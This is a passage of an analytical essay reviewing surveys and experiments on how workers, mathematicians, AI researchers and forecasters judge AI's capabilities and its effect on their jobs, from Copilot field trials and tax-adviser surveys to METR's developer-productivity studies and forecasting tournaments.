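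The two surveys may still agree about how capable AI seems to its users. A bookkeeper who gets twice as much done with AI may raise her estimate of a, the chance that AI could do her job, and lower her estimate of b, because she thinks her employer now values her more. Whether she ends up more or less afraid depends on which change is larger. Speed and productivity are also different things. The Boston Fed's most confident group made up only 6% of a sample drawn from surveys of about 1,300 household heads, so a few different answers could have noticeably changed its result.

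The share of workers who feared for their jobs also rose in the Boston Fed's data, from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Among respondents with doctorates, it rose from zero in 2024 to 14% in 2025. More experience with AI could have caused these increases, but so could better AI or more alarming news.

### Experiments that assign experience

A randomised experiment avoids selection effects because chance decides who gets to use AI. In the largest such experiment on AI at work, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Microsoft worked with 66 large firms to give half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, its AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Over six months, the study measured how people's work patterns changed, but not what they thought AI could do.

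*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measured beliefs about AI in a field experiment that randomly assigned some people a particular method of working with Copilot. The method caused friction on the first task, and the people assigned to it ended that task with a lower opinion of AI than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their opinion then rose faster than the control group's during the next task. Part of that rise may be a recovery from a low start, and the researchers hadn't measured beliefs before the first task. Still, one frustrating task seems to have lowered people's opinion of AI, even though the frustration came largely from the assigned method.

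In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) followed real employees for longer, but without a control group. They surveyed 124 staff of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Copilot in 2025. Most had rarely or never used it before. On a scale from 1 to 5, staff rated its usefulness 3.85 before the trial and 3.62 afterwards, while their trust in it hardly changed.

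Individual views changed more than the average did. Shoghli and colleagues sorted the staff into 35 sceptics, 19 champions and 70 people in between, based on their answers before the trial. By the end, 14 of the sceptics had become cautiously positive and 13 of the champions had become less enthusiastic. This fits the learning model, in which people with little experience should move towards whatever they see. But people who give unusually high or low answers will also tend to give more ordinary ones eight weeks later just by chance, and without a control group it's impossible to say how much of the movement was due to that. That effect can't explain why the average fell, however.

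Over the eight weeks, the staff also seem to have learned what Copilot was good for, and asking them only whether AI was useful would have missed most of this. Among those whose overall opinion held steady or improved, 71% had expected to use it for data and charts but only 44% did, while 86% had expected to use it for summarising and 93% did.

The same people who found Copilot less useful than they had expected became more anxious about what it might do to their work. The share worried about jobs and skills rose from under a fifth to over two-fifths, while the share worried about accuracy fell from about three-quarters to well under half. The survey grouped jobs and skills together, so some of them may have been worried about losing their skills rather than their jobs.

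### Experiments that assign information

Telling people about AI costs much less than giving it to them, and more researchers have tried it, but information doesn't always change people's beliefs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants were told how accurate an AI's recommendations were. This shifted their beliefs about one kind of recommendation but had no statistically significant effect on their overall belief in the AI's accuracy, which was 68.2 out of 100, compared with 67.0 among those who received no information.

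In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) found larger changes among employers. They invited everyone on Germany's register of tax advisers to take part and analysed answers from 1,736, most of them self-employed with small firms. Respondents estimated what share of the core tasks in each of four occupations could be automated in 2024. A randomly chosen control group then saw only their own answers again, while the others saw theirs next to expert figures from Germany's Institute for Employment Research for either two or all four of the occupations. Everyone then gave new estimates.

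| Occupation | Experts' figure | Respondents who started below it | Average rise after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The control group hardly changed its estimates, so the information caused the rises. People who saw figures for only two occupations also raised their estimates for the other two. Brüll and colleagues then asked how much weight respondents gave to the experts, using a formula much like the one for the programmer and the archivist:

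new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × experts' figure

If λ is 0.25, a person who thought 22% of a tax adviser's tasks could be automated would raise that estimate to 32%, and a person who started at 50% would raise it to 53%. People whose estimates were furthest from the experts' should therefore move the most. They did for clerks and assistants, but for tax advisers, who made up nearly all the respondents, Brüll and colleagues couldn't distinguish λ from zero. Respondents raised the estimate for their own occupation by nine points on average, but those who had started far below the experts' figure didn't clearly raise it more than those who had started close to it. They seem to have taken the message as a general hint that automation had got further than they thought, and given little weight to the number itself.

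Brüll and colleagues describe the employers as underestimating automation, which is true only if the experts are right. The experts' figures count tasks that a computer or computer-controlled machine could do on its own, including work that ordinary accounting software could do long before ChatGPT. By this measure, 100% of a tax clerk's tasks could be automated, yet German firms have had trouble finding enough clerks for years. The employers also gave their new estimates moments after seeing the experts' figures, so those estimates may reflect deference more than lasting belief.

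The employers' plans changed less than their beliefs. They expected higher profits and planned more training, but did not change their plans for hiring or dismissals. Some explained that clients want confidentiality and a person to talk to, or still bring in a year's receipts in a box. In the terms used above, a rose while b stayed low.

Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers underestimated how much of their occupation could be automated. After learning the actual extent, they became about five points more willing to take further training. In an earlier experiment by Golin and Rauh, such information increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain.

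These experiments show that information and experience can both change people's beliefs about AI, at least for a while. None of them ran the best test of whether the gap between heavy and light users comes from using AI, which would be to give AI to, say, half the nurses in a hospital and ask both halves a year later what they think it can do.

### How mathematicians changed their expectations in 2026

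Mathematicians revised their expectations of AI within months, many without having used it much. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane. OpenAI published ten more AI results in mathematics and computer science in August, and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was announced in September.

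For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said it had gone down. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, over three-quarters said AI had made them less motivated to do research.

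Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. A falling chance of staying in mathematics also doesn't show what respondents think AI can do, because some thought universities would use AI as an excuse to cut funding and others didn't enjoy working with it. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI for research disliked doing so. About 17% of all respondents were paying $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT.

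The written answers show more clearly what people had learned from using AI. One respondent was getting more done, because they could now work on several projects at once, but had become much more pessimistic. They expected AI to overtake them within a year or so, even at choosing problems and seeing how the pieces fit together. Another gave AI a small lemma to prove, got a faulty proof and dismissed the exercise as a waste of time and money. Like the programmer and the archivist, these two had seen different amounts of evidence, and it supported different conclusions.

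Mathematicians could learn from the year's results without using AI themselves. One doctoral student who refused to use it still found it demotivating, because students who did use it were publishing more. Others had become afraid to work on well-known open problems in case AI solved them first. A famous problem is an unusually good test of ability because mathematicians know how many people have failed to solve it and can check the proof. Few occupations have a similar test. A nurse who hears that AI handled a difficult patient's care plan well can't tell how difficult the patient was or whether the plan worked.

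Public results are also biased, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones their models failed to solve. A person who learns only from announcements will therefore tend to overestimate AI's success rate. Judging AI only by one failed attempt to prove a lemma tends to produce an underestimate.

Nearly all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released over 700 more solutions, so the survey was out of date almost as soon as it closed. Around the same time, the mathematician and Fields medalist Terence Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. DeepTech reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with Claude roughly a month later, in about 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

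Established mathematicians could be as impressed by AI as the graduate students were, but much less upset. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) called AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage in his career, having used it to prove new theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. He also wanted mathematicians to protect what AI might irreversibly destroy. He and the graduate students largely agree that AI can do research mathematics, but the students are still trying to start the kind of career he already has.

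## Why do people misjudge AI in work they do not do, and in their own?

Nearly everyone has first-hand knowledge of only a few occupations, so they have to guess what AI can do in the rest. A mathematician who has watched AI prove theorems, for example, knows a good deal about AI in mathematics but has to guess about AI in nursing. These guesses may go wrong because people infer too much from the little they have seen AI do, or because they believe what suits them.

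### What one answer suggests about the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such guesses. They recruited respondents online, showed them a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets used to test AI, on subjects from mathematics and law to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 before-and-after judgments.

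For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model on the answers to predict which pairs would change people's minds. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably affect people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect their expectations about arithmetic. The predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was higher after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

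Reasonable guesses were sometimes wrong. People who saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of who was playing where in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

Vafa and colleagues point out that this can make a better system less useful than a worse one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who correctly judges the first model's ability gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal amounts of all three kinds of work. It gets a third of the work wrong.

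They looked for this effect in eight real models. When they gave mistakes and successes equal weight, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When they weighted mistakes heavily enough to represent a user who wants to be 99% sure, expectations fitted GPT-4 worst, which suggests that people trusted it too widely. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, because the scores in that test ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations were the small model's predictions, not answers from people who had seen those systems.

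Shumer's essay generalizes from coding to law, finance and medicine, a much bigger leap than any in this experiment. The survey suggests that most people wouldn't make that leap after seeing one good answer. A programmer who has used coding agents for a year might, especially if she thinks of a contract as being like a program, with definitions, conditions and cross-references. She would be partly right, because models that score well on general tests of ability also tend to do better at office work, so progress in coding is some evidence of progress elsewhere. But it is much weaker evidence of the level AI has reached in law, which had the lowest success rate of any field in Mertens and colleagues' ratings.

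### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People also pay attention to how hard a task looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI as they would judge a person, assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Difficulty is a good guide to what a person can do, since someone who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add up a shopping bill, and someone who can't add up the bill won't solve the equation.

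Suppose someone applies this rule to AI. She thinks AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and she expects strong and weak AI to succeed about as often as strong and weak people do.

| What she sees | Chance if AI is strong | Chance if AI is weak | Her belief afterwards that AI is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails an easy task | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| It fails a hard task | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| It does an easy task | 98% | 80% | 55% |
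| It does a hard task | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose that AI's mistakes in fact have nothing to do with how hard a task is for people. Strong AI fails at 20% of tasks of every kind, and weak AI at 40%. Her belief that AI is strong should then fall to 33% after any failure and rise to 57% after any success.

A teacher asks AI to divide 28 pupils into groups, and it makes six groups of five. No competent colleague would do that, so she puts the chance that AI is capable at 9%, when one failure should have left her at 33%. A programmer watches AI find a fault that his team had been chasing for a week, and he puts the chance at 80%, when 57% would have been justified. They reach opposite opinions by applying the same rule, which is sensible for judging people.

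Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave all 414 problems to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right and was no more likely to fail on problems people found hard than on ones they found easy.

In one study, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers, and another 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right but only 65% of the hardest. They were too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. Predicted accuracy fell half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for human test-takers, so people didn't treat ChatGPT exactly like a person.

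Next, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their prediction for another. As in the table, a success changed their prediction more when the problem was hard, and a failure changed it more when the problem was easy, but the effects were smaller than in the made-up example. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on one of the hardest problems raised people's prediction about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was about five points.

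These participants had no stake in whether ChatGPT was good at school mathematics, and Dreyfuss and Raux paid them extra for accurate predictions. People can evidently misjudge AI in this way even when self-interest gives them no reason to.

Practice did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to AI or to a person, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to give people the easy problems and AI the hard ones. With ten problems of each kind, that would yield about 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from giving AI everything and 10.1 from giving people everything. When AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when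 the experimenters presented it as a plain black box. These shares are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but they suggest that a chatty, humanlike product encourages people to judge it by human standards.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea on a website for parents, whose chatbot sometimes answers the wrong question. They showed parents real failures that other parents had rated as equally useless, though some were stranger than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install one or from a comparison of baby foods, but only the comparison seems absurd. Afterwards, 49% of parents who saw the less absurd failures asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the absurd ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the absurd failures put people off a tool that would probably have helped them.

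Other experiments suggest the same. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if it made its mistakes on tasks labelled "easy". In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

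But one silly answer may have less effect than it appears to. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants who had just seen AI contradict something they were nearly certain of took account of its next recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original gap seems to have come from people who hold extreme opinions and seldom listen to AI anyway.

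None of these experiments compared occupations, and the two main ones used AI systems that are long out of date. Applying their findings to the teacher and the programmer is therefore plausible but untested. Still, the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index showed that what is hard for people continues to differ from what is hard for AI.

### Other people's jobs

Workers often say that AI endangers other people's jobs more than their own. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, the Economic Innovation Group's survey of over 1,500 American workers, found that about 24% called AI a direct threat to their own career, while 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI* found that only 6% of workers thought AI would replace their job. This pattern predates ChatGPT. Fortune (2016) reported a Pew survey in which 80% of Americans expected their own profession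 to exist in much the same form 50 years later.

The two kinds of answer can both be right, even though the difference between them looks like wishful thinking. If every industry laid off one worker in ten because of AI, everyone who expected layoffs in their industry would be right, and nine in ten workers would be right to expect to keep their own jobs. That could also explain why the Boston Fed's respondents expected job cuts in their industry much more often than they feared for their own jobs.

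Not everyone thinks this way, either. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that workers in the United States and Britain saw AI as worse for society than for themselves, while those in Denmark and India saw the opposite. White-collar workers were also more likely than manual and service workers to think AI would replace them within ten years (40% versus 29%, including those who called it only "somewhat likely"). If professional pride generally made people deny that a machine could do their work, the workers who care most about status should have been the least worried about their own jobs. Instead, they were among the more worried in this survey, and less concerned about AI's effect on society.

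All of these surveys concern fear of job loss. Brüll and colleagues asked German tax advisers directly about capability, in other people's jobs as well as their own. The advisers ranked tax clerks' work as the easiest to automate, then that of certified assistants, and put auditors and advisers last. This ranking flattered the advisers, but the outside experts' ranking was much the same. Most advisers also gave lower estimates than the experts for all four occupations. As employers, they stood to save money if software could do a clerk's work, yet they underestimated how much of it could be automated, at least by the experts' broad definition of automation.

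### The parts of a job that outsiders don't see

One innocent reason people might think their own job is harder to automate than other people's is that they know the hidden parts of their own. A hotel guest sees the receptionist check people in and answer the phone, but not how she decides which wedding parties to keep on separate corridors.

Suppose that a receptionist and a translator each have 20 tasks of equal length, and that outsiders know about only ten of them. In both jobs, AI can do seven of the tasks that outsiders know about and two of the others. Each worker correctly estimates that AI can do 45% of her own job (9 of 20 tasks), but she estimates 70% for the other's job because she knows about only ten of its tasks, and AI can do seven of those. Even without vanity, each therefore believes that the other's job is 25 percentage points more exposed to AI than her own, although the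 two are equally exposed.

A worker can know that the hidden tasks exist without knowing whether AI can do them. The receptionist may never have given AI the list of wedding guests, and may assume that a computer can't do anything she finds hard to explain. If AI could do six of the ten hidden tasks, the true share would be 13/20, or 65%, and her estimate of 45% would be further off than the translator's 70%. Long experience teaches people more hidden tasks but also gives them more to be proud of, so either could explain Anthropic's finding that experienced workers give lower estimates than beginners.

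### What AI researchers expected of AI research

AI researchers know AI and have also been asked when it will take over their own work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 of them. The table gives the median number of years they expected before it would be feasible to automate each job, grouped by where they had studied as undergraduates.

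| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |

All three groups put their own job last by decades. The dates for it run from about 2096 to 2140.

The same researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat people at every task within 45 years, and AI research is presumably made of tasks. When the question was about every occupation, the figure was 122 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and their answers were just as inconsistent. They expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2047 but to be able to take over all occupations only by 2116. Grace and colleagues suspect that the wording is at least partly responsible.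 Another reason may be that "surgeon" or "AI researcher" makes people think of everything the job involves, including its hidden parts, whereas a "task" sounds clearly defined. Wording can't explain why the forecast for AI researchers was later than the one for surgeons, though, since the question had the same form for both.

In 2023 the researchers also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs drew the most answers, 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. The category covers programmers, mathematicians and AI researchers, and by 2026 it included some of the people whose work AI had changed most.

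Some of the forecasts are already wrong. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, ten years longer than they expected it to need to wire a new house. AI took about three years, as Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem. The forecasts for AI research have held up better so far. Respondents expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and when Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended research in 2026, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

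Some of the researchers' error about AI research came from underestimating how fast AI would improve in general, rather than from vanity about their own work. Most of them weren't mathematicians, yet their dates for mathematics were also far too late. The date for all tasks came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

### Asking workers and AI experts about the same tasks

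*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compares workers' views with those of AI experts. Its database, WORKBank, covers 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. From January to May 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated what existing systems could do.

Workers rated how much they would want AI to do each task if it could do it completely. They favoured this overall for 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of AI's capability. This doesn't show that workers misjudged AI, because they were told to assume it could do each task and asked only how much they wanted it to.

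Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they worried about losing their jobs (−0.22). Those in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and one respondent who welcomed help with tedious work added "No content creation". But enjoyment and fear of job loss each explain, on their own, less than a tenth of the variation in workers' wishes.

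Another question came closer to a capability judgment. Workers and experts rated how much human involvement each task needs, from none to essential. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on the remaining quarter or so. The question asked how much collaboration would be needed to do the task effectively, so workers who took it literally were giving an opinion about AI, although Shao and colleagues treat the answers as wishes. Workers who were only defending their jobs would not have rated people as less necessary than the experts did on about a quarter of the tasks.

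The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they were rating other people's work. They judged human involvement essential to most of the work in only two occupations, aerospace engineering and mathematics. Within 18 months, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians do more than prove theorems, so the rating may still be partly right, but AI experts can evidently misjudge unfamiliar occupations too.

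In spoken interviews, 28% of the workers expressed fear or another negative feeling about using AI. Of these, 45% said they didn't trust it to be accurate or capable enough, about twice the 23% who said they feared it would replace them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their real opinions because they feared for their jobs or thought their employers might be watching.

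### Developers describing the limits of automation

Software developers have watched AI take over parts of their own work, so their account of what remains is particularly useful. Krzywdzinski (2026), in *What do software developers think about the automation of their work*, surveyed 1,731 of them in eleven countries for the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin. They described moderate automation in every area of their work, with people still central to planning, coordination and solving problems, and expected much more within five years. They also reported that as automation increases, the remaining tasks become less standardised, and they still need to solve problems and work with colleagues.

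This may be hidden knowledge like the receptionist's, but it is also what developers would want to be true. Most developers were cautiously optimistic about their careers, but those who already worked in highly automated settings were significantly more worried about their job security. Perhaps they had seen how much AI could do, or firms that automate heavily are also more willing to dismiss people.

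Python Software Verband's *AI Isn't Replacing Developers, It's Reshaping Their Work* is another case where people with inside knowledge also have an interest in the answer. The association, which runs a German conference for Python programmers, surveyed its community in June 2026 and received 383 responses. Nine in ten of those who answered a question about new tasks said AI had given them some, most often checking its output. The association concluded that "AI isn't cutting jobs." Its members know more than most people about programming with AI, but anyone who had lost a job and left the field probably wouldn't have been on its mailing list.

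### Who gains from which answer?

The charge of self-interest applies to both sides. People who work at AI companies gain when investors and customers believe AI will soon do almost anything, and they may like to think they are building something historic. Lawyers, doctors and tax advisers gain when clients believe only a qualified person can do the work. These professions may also have a reason to exaggerate AI's abilities when they ask the government to protect them from it.

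If self-interest alone drove Anthropic's staff, they should have exaggerated what AI can do today as well as what it will do by 2030, but Sacher and colleagues found that their answers about the present were close to the public's. People may let their hopes sway their judgment mainly on claims nobody can check yet. AI experts have also been more cautious than non-experts in the past. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked which of 70 occupations automation would put at risk within two decades. The AI experts chose 31.1 on average and the non-experts 36.5.

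A proven motive for a belief makes the person's word weaker evidence, by an amount that can be calculated, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a client thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can't yet do her solicitor's work, and the solicitor tells her that it can't. If solicitors say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, she should raise her estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If they say it 90% of the time either way, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. In both cases, the solicitor's denial gives her no reason to conclude that AI probably can do the work. Likewise, an AI company employee's claim that it can gives her no reason to conclude that it probably can't.

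By this reasoning, people who say something against their own interest deserve more attention. The young mathematician who expected AI to overtake them within about a year had good reason to hope it would not.

### How to tell bias from knowledge

Researchers could test why people misjudge AI by asking nurses, lawyers and programmers to predict how well it will do on specific tasks from their own work and each other's. Independent graders would then mark AI's attempts without knowing the predictions. If lawyers predict the legal results accurately but expect too much of AI in nursing, they have inside knowledge of law and are missing the hidden parts of nursing. If they predict the nursing results accurately but underestimate AI in law, self-interest or pride is the likelier cause.

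Paying people for accurate predictions would also help distinguish defensiveness from error. Someone who is only defending a position has a reason to drop it when it costs them money, but someone who is mistaken will stay mistaken, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did. The payments would have to be more than a few cents, and they might not change the answers of people who have sincerely talked themselves into a belief.

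Researchers could also compare people who know a job equally well but have different things at stake in it. A recently retired nurse knows the parts of nursing that outsiders don't see, but has no job to lose. A partner who owns a law firm may profit if AI replaces the associates, who would lose their jobs. If retired and working nurses give the same estimates of what AI can do, self-interest probably has little effect on their judgment. If the partner and the associates disagree about how well AI handles the same contract, self-interest may be part of the reason, provided they used the same AI.

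The most direct test of bias against AI would compare how professionals grade the same work with and without a label showing whether AI or a person produced it. GDPval's graders weren't told which work was AI's, so they couldn't have marked it down to protect their jobs unless they guessed. If another group of lawyers graded the same documents with labels and gave AI lower marks than the first group did, the difference would measure their bias against it.

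## Are those who work closest to AI better at forecasting it?

AI experts have forecast AI benchmark scores more accurately than other skilled forecasters, though both groups underestimated the scores. The main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, either superforecasters or experts in a relevant field, made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared these answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

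| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the actual MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected in 2022, and that one surprise raised all four results. If the results count as a single test, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the experts understood AI better. Multiplying the ratios would put the odds at about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as four independent tests.

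Across all the tournament's questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts were further off. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. The experts expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. Some of their success with AI may have come from a general optimism about their own field.

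Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Educated members of the public did much worse than either group of forecasters, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants. None of these comparisons is between occupations.

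Early results from LEAP, the institute's newer panel, also suggest that experts expect too little of AI. The median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard programming problems mentioned earlier, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance to AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the experts probably thought most of that chance lay in later years.

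Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.39 levels for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

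### Test scores and their consequences

Forecasters with AI experience do worse on questions about how people react to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

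Their median forecasts for most benchmarks were good. They predicted 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Their largest benchmark miss was on cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by then, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. General enthusiasm for AI can't explain both errors, because they underestimated customers' interest and overestimated voters' concern. Epoch AI suggests they had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks.

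### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge AI's effect on work they know very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. Each developer listed real tasks from a project they had worked on for five years on average, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

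Before the 246 tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. AI increased their working time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Outside experts had detailed information about the trial, but their forecasts were even less accurate than the developers' own. Machine learning experts predicted a time saving of 38% and economists 39%, so knowing more about AI or productivity didn't help. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions, which may have made AI less useful than in simpler experiments.

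That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warned that the trial's results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

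Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI, and AI might save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If he submitted only the seven, the measured saving would be 5%, although the average across all ten would be 27.5%. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound.

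METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two AI models and doesn't measure how much faster developers are with AI than without it. It was also a pilot on one task whose result a computer can measure exactly.

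So the developers' belief that AI made them faster was false in early 2025 and is probably true now, but it would still be unwise to rely on their estimates of how much faster. Saving one person time may also create work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records of 22,000 developers compiled by the software firm Faros AI. Individual developers kept their gains, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster than those gains.

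### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about how computers learn to recognise images, but he had never worked as a radiologist.

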